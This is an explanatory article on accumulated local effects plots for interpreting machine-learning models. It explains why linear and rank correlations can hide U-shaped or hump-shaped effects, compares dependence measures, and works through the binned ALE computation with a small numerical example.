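# Accumulated local effects plots and the non-monotonic effects that a linear correlation hides

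## What is a feature's effect on a model's predictions?

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are a tool of interpretable machine learning, which studies how a fitted model turns its inputs into predictions. An ALE plot is usually a curve showing how the predictions change as one input changes. The main alternative is the older partial dependence plot. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) describes both as widely used for models too complicated to interpret directly.

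These models learn from records in which the outcome is already known. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, trained a neural network on records from Capital Bikeshare, a bicycle rental scheme in Washington, D.C. Each of the 17,393 rows covers one hour in 2011 or 2012. Eleven columns describe the hour (its month, time of day, temperature, humidity, wind speed and so on), and these are the features, or predictors. A twelfth column gives the outcome, which is the number of bikes rented.

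### The model as a function

A trained model is a prediction function, f(x₁, ..., x_d), that takes one value for each of d features and returns a single number. For bike rentals, the number is a predicted count. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient survives, it is usually a probability.

The fitted model f only approximates the average outcome among all cases with exactly those feature values, written E[Y | X = x], which is known only in simulations. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) takes f as given and examines only how the features act on it mathematically. If careless tuning or bad data produced a poor f, even an accurate description of f will mislead people who wanted to learn about bikes. Zhu and Apley consider this a fault of the model, because an interpretation method can only be expected to describe the available f accurately.

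In a simple enough model nobody needs a plot, because the formula already gives the answer. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, to show where this stops working. Their linear model of mathematics grades comes out as

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

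where 12.55 is the average grade in Portuguese. One more point in Portuguese adds 0.77 points to the prediction, for every student. They then fit a three-layer neural network to all the available features, and the mean squared error on held-out students drops from 16.0 to 8.9. The network's formula is short too:

f(x) = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

The W's are tables of fitted weights, the b's are fitted offsets, and the σ's are fixed functions that the network applies at each layer. This formula determines every prediction exactly. But a large weight in W₁ may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights, so no single number in the formula gives a feature's effect as 0.77 did in the linear model.

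Tree models are too large for a reader to see a feature's effect in them. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of thresholds (is it above 12 °C? is it a working day?) and gives the same prediction to all cases that end up in the same leaf. In one of Apley's toy examples, the outcome was x₁ + x₂² with no noise, and a tree of roughly the best size for predicting it from 200 points had 100 leaves. Boosted trees add up many trees, often hundreds, with each new tree correcting the errors of the ones before. One can print all the thresholds, but nobody would recover x₁ + x₂² by reading them.

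*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) points out that even logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, has a mild form of the problem. The model's coefficients act on the log-odds of the outcome, so the same coefficient can change the predicted probability by different amounts for different people. With a coefficient of 1, a one-unit increase in the feature raises a predicted probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 95% only to about 98%.

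### Steps and slopes

The alternative to reading the formula is to experiment on the function. A feature's effect is the change in prediction when that feature changes and the others stay put. Scholbeck and colleagues give an example from a dataset on housing in Boston, in which each row is a census tract. One tract has 6.54 rooms per dwelling on average. Change that entry to 7.54, leave the crime rate, the tax rate and everything else in the row alone, and subtract the old prediction from the new one:

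f(7.54, the rest) − f(6.54, the rest)

A feature's effect on a prediction can be measured as a finite difference, f(xⱼ + h, the rest) − f(xⱼ, the rest), where f is the prediction function, xⱼ is the feature and h is the step size. Dividing by h gives the average slope of f over that step. If f is smooth, this slope approaches the partial derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ as h shrinks towards zero.

The derivative and the finite difference can differ a lot when f is curved. For f(x) = x², the derivative at x = 0.5 is 1, but increasing x by one unit, to 1.5, raises the prediction by 2. For this reason, Scholbeck and colleagues recommend reporting finite differences. The derivative is even less informative for a tree, whose prediction is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, because it is zero almost everywhere, however much the feature matters. When Scholbeck and colleagues fit a tree to a quadratic relationship,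 the derivative at x = −2.5 is zero, but the finite difference between −2.5 and −1.5 is not, because the prediction jumps between those points.

### Rising, falling and turning

An effect is monotonic if it never reverses direction. In Apley's neural network, predicted bike rentals fall steadily as the wind picks up.

A hump-shaped effect rises and then falls. For example, predicted bike rentals increase with the "feeling temperature", which accounts for humidity and breeze, until about 26 °C. They then decrease, presumably because few people enjoy cycling in great heat. The effect of outdoor temperature on household energy use is U-shaped. Energy use falls as homes need less heating, then rises as they need more air conditioning.

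Hump-shaped and U-shaped effects are both non-monotonic, and the feature value at which the direction changes is called a turning point. An effect can have several turning points. In the bike model, the effect of the time of day peaks at about 8 am, dips through the late morning and early afternoon, and peaks again at 5 to 6 pm. A single number such as the Pearson correlation, which measures linear association, cannot show these turning points.

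### Additive models, interactions and dependent features

So far "the effect" of a feature has sounded like one thing, the same for every row of the data. Whether it is depends on the model. A model is additive in xⱼ if one can write it as

f(x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) + (a part that does not involve xⱼ)

The second part cancels in a finite difference, which leaves fⱼ(xⱼ + h) − fⱼ(xⱼ), whatever values the other features take. A generalized additive model is a sum of one-feature curves like fⱼ (possibly followed by a fixed transformation, as in logistic regression), so one can plot each curve directly.

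Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the bike data, the hour of the day interacts with the type of day, and *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) plots the hour's effect separately for working days and days off. Rentals peak with the morning and evening commutes on working days, but have one broad peak around midday on days off. An additive model has to average the two curves into one, which makes it less accurate.

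The table below illustrates the next distinctions using invented figures for 100 hours of bike rental, with only two features. The last two columns show two different models' predicted rentals per hour.

| Temperature | Weather | Hours in the data | Additive model | Model with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | dry | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 °C | rain | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 25 °C | dry | 40 | 200 | 200 |
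| 25 °C | rain | 10 | 160 | 90 |

In the additive model, going from 10 °C to 25 °C adds 100 rentals whether or not it rains. In the model with an interaction, the same increase adds 100 rentals in dry weather but only 30 when it rains.

The column of hours describes the data and doesn't depend on either model. Temperature and weather are dependent features here, meaning that knowing one gives information about the other. The marginal distribution of the weather covers all 100 hours, of which 50 are dry and 50 are wet. The conditional distribution of the weather, given a temperature, covers only the hours at that temperature. At 10 °C, 10 of the 50 hours are dry, or 20%, compared with 80% at 25 °C. If the features were independent, both figures would equal the marginal 50%.

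A single curve for the whole dataset requires an average over rows, so the choice among these distributions can matter. It makes no difference for the additive model, where warming adds 100 rentals in every row. For the model with an interaction, the average effect is 65 rentals over the marginal distribution, 44 over the weather typical of 10 °C (20% of 100 plus 80% of 30), and 86 over the weather typical of 25 °C. All three averages are correct, but they are taken over different mixtures of hours. So when features interact, "the average effect of temperature" is ambiguous unless we specify which rows were averaged.

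Dependence of this kind is normal in observational data. Apley notes that the bike features are highly correlated, for example month with temperature and temperature with feeling temperature.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask what a feature does may want to know how the feature and the outcome vary together in the data, how the model uses the feature, or what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world.

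In the introduction to a booklet on the limits of interpretation methods, Renkl describes a pneumonia dataset in which patients with a history of asthma died less often than other patients. Hospitals had sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Models trained on these records predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, even though asthma does not protect against pneumonia.

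In that example, the data and the model matched but both misrepresented the world. The data and the model can also differ. In the invented table, the additive model predicts an average of 68 rentals for the 50 cold hours and 192 for the 50 warm ones, a difference of 124. The model adds exactly 100 rentals for warmth. The other 24 come from the weather, because the warm hours are mostly dry.

The gap between a feature's effect on the predictions and the pattern in the data can be much larger. Zhu and Apley consider the linear model f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and have correlation ρ. One more unit of x₁ changes the prediction by β₁, whatever ρ is. But among cases that share a value of x₁, the average value of x₂ is ρx₁, so the average prediction in the data rises with x₁ at a rate of β₁ + ρβ₂. If both coefficients are 1 and ρ is −0.9,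 that rate is 0.1. Someone who looked only at that rate would think x₁ hardly matters, although its coefficient is 1. Conditional averages like these may also show an effect for a feature that the model does not use, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*.

The right definition of a feature's effect depends on its purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues this for Shapley values, which split a prediction into one contribution per feature, and concludes that neither way of handling dependent features is right in general. An auditor checking whether a credit model gives older applicants lower scores needs to know how the model behaves, even if that behavior doesn't reflect any real relationship. A scientist usually studies the model only to learn about the phenomenon it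 represents. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that much research on interpretation conflates these two goals, which makes it unclear what can be concluded from a given plot.

An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve mainly shows how a feature affects a model's predictions. The method splits the feature's range into intervals, takes the average change in prediction across each interval for the observations in it, and adds up these changes from left to right. Apley introduced it in 2016, and Apley and Zhu published the journal version in 2020.

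## Why can a U-shaped effect have a correlation near zero?

The Pearson correlation between two variables can be zero even when one of them determines the other completely. The reason lies in the covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation. For variables X and Y with means μ_X and μ_Y,

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)]

where E stands for the average over all observations. An observation contributes a positive product if X and Y are both above their means or both below them, and a negative product if they are on opposite sides. The covariance depends on the units (switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies it by 1.8), so the Pearson correlation divides it by the two standard deviations:

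r = Cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and reaches those limits only if every point falls on one sloping straight line.

Suppose X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 once each, and Y = X². Then Y is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2. X has a mean of 0, so multiplying each X by the matching Y's deviation from 2 gives −4, 1, 0, −1 and 4. These products add up to zero, so r = 0. Yet the correlation is 0.96 for the three points from 0 to 2 and −0.96 for the three from −2 to 0.

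The same thing happens for any X whose distribution is symmetric about zero, provided its third moment is finite:

Cov(X, X²) = E[X³] − E[X] E[X²] = E[X³] = 0

If X is distributed symmetrically around zero, E[X] and E[X³] are both zero because positive and negative values cancel. The covariance of X and X², which is E[X³] − E[X]E[X²], is therefore also zero, even though X determines X² exactly.

### The covariance as a weighted sum of slopes

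Symmetry explains this one case. A more general formula shows what happens for other curves and other distributions.

Let Y = g(X), where g is a smooth function, and let μ be the mean of X and a its lowest possible value. Since X − μ averages zero, subtracting the constant g(a) from g(X) leaves the covariance unchanged:

Cov(X, g(X)) = E[(X − μ)(g(X) − g(a))]

The difference g(X) − g(a) is the integral of the slope g'(t) from a up to X. We can also integrate over the whole range of X, if we multiply the slope by 1{X > t}, which is 1 when X is greater than t and 0 otherwise. Exchanging the average and the integral then gives

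Cov(X, g(X)) = ∫ g'(t) w(t) dt, where w(t) = E[(X − μ) 1{X > t}]

(If X has no lowest value, as with a normal distribution, any other starting point leads to the same formula.)

The weight w(t) is never negative. When t is above the mean, only observations with a positive X − μ count towards it. When t is below the mean, w(t) equals E[(μ − X) 1{X ≤ t}], because the deviations above and below t must sum to zero, and this is also never negative. Putting g(x) = x into the formula shows that the weights integrate to the variance of X. The slope of the least-squares line, which is the covariance divided by the variance, is therefore a weighted average of the slopes of g. A U-shaped curve has negative slopes where it falls and positive slopes where it rises, and r is zero when these cancel in the weighted average.

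Economists know this result as Yitzhaki's theorem. Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, argued that regression coefficients are weighted averages of the slopes between adjacent sample points. In the five-point example, those slopes are −3, −1, 1 and 3, with weights 2, 3, 3 and 2, so the weighted sum is −6 − 3 + 3 + 6 = 0. Heckman (2023), in *Theil Interpretation of Regression*, gives an equivalent version that averages the slopes between all pairs of points, weighting each pair by its squared horizontal distance. In the example, the pair at −2 and 2 has the most weight, and its slope is zero.

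Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Revised Yitzhaki*, state the theorem for whole distributions, in the form above. Their slides also say that the weights keep increasing with t, but this is a slip. The weights peak at the mean of X and fall to zero at both ends of its range, as Kunievsky (2025) explains in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*. For X uniform on [−1, 1], for instance,

w(t) = (1 − t²)/4

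which is 0.25 in the middle and less than 0.05 at t = 0.9. With g(x) = x², the falling half of the curve contributes −1/8 to the covariance and the rising half contributes +1/8.

For a normal distribution, w(t) is the variance times the density, so the formula simplifies to Cov(X, g(X)) = σ² E[g'(X)], which is Stein's lemma. The least-squares slope is then the plain average of g' over the data, with each observation counting equally. Other distributions give some observations more influence than others. An observation's weight is the ratio of w(t) to the density, which Saumard (2018) studies in *Weighted Poincaré inequalities, concentration inequalities and tail bounds related to Stein kernels*. For the uniform distribution, the ratio is (1 − t²)/2, so observations near the edges get little weight. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, it is t, so an observation at 4 counts eight times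 as much as one at 0.5. Yitzhaki warned that when income is the explanatory variable, the coefficients depend heavily on the slopes among high earners.

In real data, Y is rarely an exact function of X. The formula still holds if g(x) is the average of Y among the observations with X = x, as in Heckman and Pinto's version. For a model with several features, Y is the prediction and g(x) is the average prediction among rows where the feature equals x. That average can also be flat because the effect of a second, correlated feature offsets the effect of the first, so a zero correlation can occur without a U-shaped effect.

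### The cancellation needs balance

Outdoor temperature has a U-shaped effect on household energy use. If the curve is the same everywhere, energy use and temperature have a negative correlation in a cold region, where most of the data lie on the falling side, and a positive correlation in a hot region, where most lie on the rising side. The correlation is near zero only in climates somewhere between the two.

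To put numbers on this, let X be standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) and move the turning point to c, so that g(X) = (X − c)² = X² − 2cX + c². The covariance with X is −2c, since X² contributes nothing. The variance of g(X) is 2 + 4c². So

r = −2c / √(2 + 4c²)

| Turning point c | Observations on the rising side | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 46% | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 31% | −0.58 |
| 1 | 16% | −0.82 |

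A shift of half a standard deviation changes the correlation from zero to a value that most people would call fairly strong. From the correlation of −0.82 at c = 1, one would conclude that Y falls as X increases, but Y rises for one observation in six. The least-squares line, 2 − 2x, gives −2 at x = 2, although the true value there is 1 and the curve never goes below zero.

Hump-shaped effects have the same problem with the signs reversed. In Apley's bike model, predicted rentals peak at a feeling temperature of about 26 °C. Most hours of the year in Washington are presumably cooler than that, so the correlation is probably positive and doesn't show the decline in hot weather.

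A turning point at the mean does not guarantee balance either. Let X be exponential with mean 1, a very skewed distribution, and let g(X) = (X − 1)². Although 63% of the observations are on the falling side, r is +0.71. Below the mean, the curve can only fall from 1 to 0, because X cannot be negative. Above it, the curve rises without limit, and the large observations also get the most weight. The falling stretch contributes −0.21 to the covariance and the rising stretch +2.21.

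For any distribution with mean μ, variance σ² and third central moment μ₃ = E[(X − μ)³], the covariance of X with (X − c)² is

μ₃ − 2(c − μ)σ²

The correlation is zero when the turning point c equals μ + μ₃/(2σ²). In the exponential case, c would have to be 2, twice the mean, with 86% of observations on the falling side. So a correlation near zero does not imply that the data are split evenly between the two sides of a U.

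Other features and sampling noise make r still harder to interpret. Other features add to the variance of the predictions, which pulls r toward zero. If independent features account for half of that variance, the −0.58 in the table shrinks to −0.41. Sampling noise can also be large. For a standard normal X and Y = X², the sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 2.2/√n, compared with 1/√n for independent variables. With 100 observations, a perfectly balanced U could easily produce an r of 0.2 or −0.2.

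### Rank correlations fail in the same way

Analysts who worry about curvature often switch to rank correlations. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks of X and Y. A pair of observations is concordant if the one with the larger X also has the larger Y, and discordant if it has the smaller Y. Kendall's τ is the probability that a randomly drawn pair is concordant minus the probability that it is discordant.

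Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ equal 1 for any relationship that always rises, however curved, such as Y = e^X. But they only measure whether Y tends to rise or fall overall as X increases. Replacing X by −X turns every concordant pair into a discordant one, and vice versa. If X is symmetric about zero and Y = X², this replacement leaves the distribution of X and every value of Y unchanged, so the two kinds of pairs are equally common and τ is zero. The same argument works for ρ. *On a copula product characterizing independence and perfect functional dependence* (Ansari, 2026) gives this example with a normal X, for which Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are all zero.

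Kendall's coefficient is easy to work out for off-centre U's. With Y = (X − c)², a pair is concordant exactly when its midpoint lies to the right of c. For a standard normal X and c = 1, this gives τ = −0.84, close to the Pearson value. For the exponential X with the turning point at its mean, it gives τ = −0.19, while Pearson's r is +0.71. Neither sign describes a U fairly, and they differ for the same noiseless curve because τ only counts pairs, whereas r also depends on how far apart the values are.

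### Measures of general dependence

Distance correlation, mutual information and Chatterjee's coefficient are zero only if X and Y are independent, unlike linear correlation.

Distance correlation compares two tables of distances. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, start with the distance |X_k − X_l| between every pair of observations. They subtract the average of each row and each column and add back the overall average, which gives a table of centred distances A_kl. The same steps for Y give B_kl. Then

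dCor² = (mean of A_kl B_kl) / √((mean of A_kl²)(mean of B_kl²))

The distance correlation is the square root of this, and lies between 0 and 1. It can detect a U-shaped relationship because observations that are close together in X are also close together in Y, whichever side of the U they are on. The difference from Pearson's r persists in large samples. In *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (2014), six of nine test patterns have Pearson correlations near zero even with 10,000 points, while their distance correlations are clearly above zero.

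Mutual information compares the joint distribution of X and Y with the one they would have if they were independent. It is the average of

log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is the joint probability or density, and p(x) and p(y) are the separate ones. In the five-point example it is 1.52 bits.

Chatterjee's coefficient, ξ, which Chatterjee (2019) introduced in *A new coefficient of correlation*, measures how close Y is to being a function of X. Sort the n observations by X, and let r_i be the rank of the i-th observation's Y. If there are no ties,

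ξ_n = 1 − 3 Σ |r_{i+1} − r_i| / (n² − 1)

If Y is a function of X, observations with neighbouring values of X usually have similar values of Y, so the ranks of Y change little from one observation to the next and ξ_n is close to 1. If Y is unrelated to X, the ranks change much more and ξ_n is close to 0. For 100 evenly spaced points on a U, with the turning point slightly off centre to avoid ties, the ranks mostly change by 2 at a time and ξ_n is 0.94. On a straight line they change by 1, and ξ_n is 0.97. When X and Y are independent, ξ_n exceeds about 0.10 in only 5% of samples of this size.

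The next table compares the measures when X is uniform on [−1, 1] and there is no noise. The values are for the full distribution, so ξ reaches exactly 1.

| Measure | Rising line, Y = X | U, Y = X² | Hump, Y = −X² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance correlation | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information | infinite | infinite | infinite |

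Mutual information is infinite here because X is continuous and determines Y exactly. With noise it would be finite.

The last three measures detect the dependence that the first three miss, but none of the six can distinguish the U from the hump. ξ also cannot tell a rising relationship from a falling one, as *Kendall and Spearman bounds for Chatterjee's rank correlation under positive dependence* (2026) points out. It can be high even when the data follow no recognizable curve. Chatterjee applied it to Francis Galton's 1875 data on the diameters of 700 sweet peas and their mother plants. ξ was about 0.92 for predicting the mother's diameter from the daughter's, but 0.11 for predicting the daughter's from the mother's. The first value is high because each recorded daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter, probably due to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded.

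Ansari and Rockel (2025) prove in *The exact region and an inequality between Chatterjee's and Spearman's rank correlations* that if Chatterjee's ξ is larger than the absolute value of Spearman's ρ, then Y is not stochastically increasing or decreasing in X. (Y is stochastically increasing if its chance of exceeding any given level never falls as X grows.) So a ξ well above |ρ| is a reason to suspect a non-monotonic relationship, although in a small sample the gap could be chance. The relationship still might not be U-shaped. In one of Chatterjee's simulated patterns, ρ is zero and ξ is positive, but the average of Y is zero everywhere and only its spread changes with X.

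These measures also differ in how well they work on limited data. Chatterjee found that ξ detects wiggly patterns better than its competitors but is weaker on smooth ones, and an ordinary U is smooth. Shi, Drton and Han (2020), in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, compared ξ with three older rank measures that can also detect any kind of dependence, and recommended the older ones for testing independence. Assunção, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Measure for Quantifying Predictive Dependence between Continuous Random Variables*, call mutual information quite challenging to estimate from data. Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, consider estimating it practical for many real applications.

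### When a scatterplot is enough

When there are only a few pairs of variables to examine, it is usually simpler to draw a scatterplot of each pair with a smoother, which shows the direction of the relationship and roughly where it turns. A smoother is a curve whose height at x is an average of Y over observations with X near x, so it estimates g, the function whose slopes the covariance averages.

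Coefficients are more useful when there are too many plots to look at. Chatterjee analysed the activity of 4,381 yeast genes, measured at 23 points in time, to find those that oscillate as cells divide. Using ξ, he selected 215 genes that none of the four competing tests did. To see their patterns, he plotted a dozen of them, with a smoother for the top six, and found strong oscillations.

For a machine-learned model, one can plot the prediction against the feature. If the feature is the model's only input, the points trace f exactly without a smoother. If there are other inputs but they are independent of the feature, the smoother estimates the feature's average effect on the predictions, including its turning points. It needs enough observations on both sides of a turning point, and a smoother that averages over too wide a range can flatten a narrow dip. If the feature is correlated with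 other inputs, the smoother mixes their effects with the feature's, so the plot may show a U even when the feature's effect in the model is not U-shaped.

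## How is an ALE curve computed from quantile bins?

An ALE curve adds up average changes in the prediction, whereas a smoother averages the predictions themselves.

### The definition for a smooth model

Let xⱼ be the feature of interest, X_rest all the other features, and x_min the lowest value of xⱼ. For a differentiable f, Apley defines the uncentred ALE curve as

g(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz, with z running from x_min to x

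The expectation averages the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ over the conditional distribution of the other features, given Xⱼ = z. The integral accumulates these average slopes from x_min to x. A slope times a distance is a change in prediction, so g(x) has the same units as the prediction, such as bikes per hour.

The function f = x₁² + x₁x₂ has slope 2x₁ + x₂ with respect to x₁. If x₂ averages zero at every value of x₁, the average slope at x₁ = z is 2z. If the lowest value of x₁ is −2, integrating the average slope from −2 to x gives g(x) = x² − 4, a parabola with its minimum at x = 0.

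*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains that differentiating f removes the main effects of the other features, and integrating the result recovers the main effect of xⱼ. Adding 5x₂² to f, for instance, would change the predictions but not the slope with respect to x₁ or the curve g.

The uncentred curve always starts at zero, which is arbitrary. Subtracting its average over the data gives the ALE curve proper:

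ALE(x) = g(x) − E[g(Xⱼ)]

If x₁ is uniform on [−2, 2], the average of x² − 4 is −8/3, so ALE(x) = x² − 4/3. Centring moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

### Models with jumps

The integral is no use for a tree, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Apley's general definition replaces slopes with finite differences. Cut the range of xⱼ into K bins with edges z₀ < z₁ < ... < z_K, and let k(x) be the number of the bin that contains x. Then

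g(x) = lim Σ E[f(z_k, X_rest) − f(z_{k−1}, X_rest) | z_{k−1} < Xⱼ ≤ z_k]

where the sum runs over the bins k = 1, ..., k(x), and the limit lets K grow while the widest bin shrinks to nothing. Each term is the average change in prediction when xⱼ moves from the lower to the upper edge of a bin, among cases that belong in that bin. The definition only applies if the limit exists and is the same however one cuts the bins.

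Apley proves that this limit equals the integral when f is smooth. The limit also exists, under some continuity conditions, when f is bounded and its average prediction has a finite number of jumps along xⱼ. The main condition is that the average prediction, with xⱼ set to a given value, changes gradually as the cases being averaged are drawn from neighbouring parts of the range. The curve is then the integral of the average slope plus the sum of the average heights of the jumps up to x.

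Suppose a tree adds 40 rentals above 12 °C in dry weather and none in the rain. If half the hours around 12 °C are dry, the ALE curve for temperature is flat except for a step up of 20 rentals at 12 °C.

### From the definition to a dataset

Real data have n rows, and nobody can take K to infinity. The estimator uses a fixed K and replaces each conditional expectation with an average over the rows in the bin:

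ĝ(x) = Σ (1/n_k) Σ [f(z_k, rest_i) − f(z_{k−1}, rest_i)]

The outer sum again runs over the bins k = 1, ..., k(x), and the inner sum runs over the n_k rows i in bin k. The term rest_i stands for row i's values of all the other features. The square bracket contains two predictions for the same row, one with xⱼ set to the bin's upper edge and one with xⱼ set to the lower edge. The row's actual value of xⱼ only determines its bin. The calculation does not use the recorded outcome, such as the number of bikes actually rented.

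Bin edges are usually quantiles of the feature. Zhu and Apley set z_k to the k/K quantile, which puts about n/K rows in each bin, and place z₀ just below the smallest observation. The lecture slides *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot* instead set z₀ to the smallest observation and count it in the first bin. The analyst chooses the number of bins, K, but repeated values can limit it. The hour of the day, for example, takes only 24 values, so many of its 100 quantiles coincide. Apley notes in *Package 'ALEPlot'*, the manual for the original R software, that the program may reduce K for features with many repeated values.

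To centre the curve, subtract

c = (1/n) Σ n_k ĝ(z_k)

where the sum runs over all K bins. This formula gives every row in a bin the height of the curve at the bin's upper edge. The whole calculation is short:

```
inputs: prediction function f, n rows of data, feature j, number of bins K

z[0] = smallest value of feature j
z[k] = k/K quantile of feature j, for k = 1, ..., K
drop repeated edges and lower K to match

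for each row i:
    find the bin k with z[k-1] < x[i,j] <= z[k]   (z[0] itself goes in bin 1)
    upper = copy of row i with feature j set to z[k]
    lower = copy of row i with feature j set to z[k-1]
    d[i]  = f(upper) - f(lower)

g[0] = 0
for k = 1, ..., K:
    g[k] = g[k-1] + average of d[i] over the rows in bin k

c = sum of n[k] * g[k] over k = 1, ..., K, divided by n
plot g[k] - c against z[k], for k = 0, ..., K
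```

### Eight observations, worked in full

The model is again f = x₁² + x₁x₂, and the data are the eight rows below. With K = 4, the edges are −2, −1.5, −0.5, 1 and 2, and the first bin includes −2. The last three columns show the prediction with x₁ moved to the lower edge of the row's bin, the prediction with it moved to the upper edge, and the difference.

| x₁ | x₂ | f | Bin | f at lower edge | f at upper edge | Difference |
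|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| −1.5 | −1 | 3.75 | 1 | 6 | 3.75 | −2.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3.75 | 0.75 | −3 |
| −0.5 | +1 | −0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 | +1 | 2 | 3 | −0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | +1 | 3.75 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The predictions are the same at −x₁ as at x₁, so the correlation between x₁ and f is exactly zero. A scatterplot of f against x₁ would not help much. As x₁ increases, the predictions rise, fall, rise and fall again, roughly in an M shape.

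The reason is that x₂ also changes from row to row. Between the first row and the second, the prediction rises from 2 to 3.75. But with x₂ held fixed, moving x₁ from −2 to −1.5 lowers the prediction by 1.25 in the first row and by 2.25 in the second. The rise comes entirely from x₂, which changes from +1 to −1.

Averaging the two differences in each bin gives the local effects, and adding these up gives the curve:

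| Edge | Local effect of the bin ending here | Running sum | Centred curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | | 0 | 2.125 |
| −1.5 | −1.75 | −1.75 | 0.375 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −3.75 | −1.625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −3 | −0.875 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.125 |

Each bin has two of the eight rows, so the centring constant c is the plain average of −1.75, −3.75, −3 and 0, which is −2.125. Subtracting c raises every point by 2.125.

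Each bin happens to contain one row with x₂ = +1 and one with x₂ = −1, so the x₁x₂ term cancels in the averages, leaving only the change in x₁². The running sum therefore equals x² − 4 at all five edges. No single row's predictions follow that curve. The prediction is lowest at x₁ = −0.5 when x₂ = +1 and at x₁ = 0.5 when x₂ = −1, while the ALE curve is lowest midway between them, at 0.

The lowest plotted point, however, is at −0.5. In the third bin, which runs from −0.5 to 1, the average effect falls by 0.25 and then rises by 1. The calculation compares only the two ends of the bin, so it records a net rise of 0.75 and the curve misses the bottom of the U. An ALE curve can't show detail within a bin, so if the effect has a single dip, the plot shows only that the turning point lies between the bin edges on either side of the lowest plotted point, here −1.5 and 1.

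Details that hardly matter in large samples can also change the curve in small ones. Under the rule in *Accumulated Local Effects*, a documentation page for the Alibi software library, an observation that falls exactly on an edge goes into the bin to its right. With that rule (and the largest value kept in the last bin), the running sum in the example becomes 0, −1.25, −4.25, −3.5 and −0.17. The curve is still a U with its lowest point at −0.5, but the dip is deeper and the ends are no longer level.

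To draw the curve, Alibi's software calculates the ALE at the bin edges and joins the points with straight lines. Between the edges, these lines lie above the parabola, so they make the valley look shallower. The straight-line curve is also slightly off-centre, with an average height of 0.125 over the eight rows, because Apley's formula for c uses only the upper edges. Both discrepancies shrink as the bins get narrower.

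### One signed average or a running total

The correlation and the ALE curve both combine falls and rises. The covariance is a single number, a weighted sum of slopes over the feature's whole range, so falls and rises can cancel each other out.

Local effects cancel in the ALE sum in the same way. In the example, the first two sum to −3.75 and the last two to +3.75, so the total over the whole range is zero. But the plot also includes the running totals at −1.5, −0.5 and 1, before the cancellation is complete, and these show the dip.

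The two calculations also weight the data differently. Suppose each of the four rows with a positive x₁ appeared ten times in the dataset. The correlation would rise from 0 to 0.34, because most of the data would now be on the rising side. With the same edges, the local effects would not change at all, since each one is an average within its own bin. Only the centring constant would be different. The shape of the curve depends on which values of the other features occur in each bin, and not on how many rows the bin has. (A bin with few rows gives a noisier average, of course.)

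The two ends of the ALE curve can be level even when the correlation is not zero. In the dataset with repeated rows, the correlation is 0.34, but the running sum still returns to zero at x₁ = 2. The difference in height between the two ends of an ALE curve is therefore no better than r at detecting a U.

### Two predictions per row

An ALE curve for one feature takes 2n predictions, two per row, regardless of the number of bins K, so the example needed 16. A partial dependence plot sets the feature to the same value in every row and averages the predictions. This takes n predictions for each plotted value, or 40 for the same five edges.

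With Apley's 17,393 hours of bike rentals and K = 100, an ALE curve needs 34,786 predictions and a partial dependence plot needs about 1.7 million. On Apley's laptop, the ALE plots took less than a second each and the partial dependence plots about five seconds. That difference is small, so the saving matters mainly for slow models, large datasets or many features. If K increases in proportion to n, the number of predictions grows like n for ALE and like n² for partial dependence.

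Apley recommends building a table with 2n rows and passing it to the model in a single call, which is usually orders of magnitude faster than looping over the rows as in the pseudocode.

The 2n predictions depend on the bin edges, so changing K means recomputing them. *RHALE* (2023) avoids this for differentiable models by computing the slope of f once at each observation. A bin's local effect is then the average slope of its rows times the bin's width, so regrouping the rows into new bins requires no further calls to the model.

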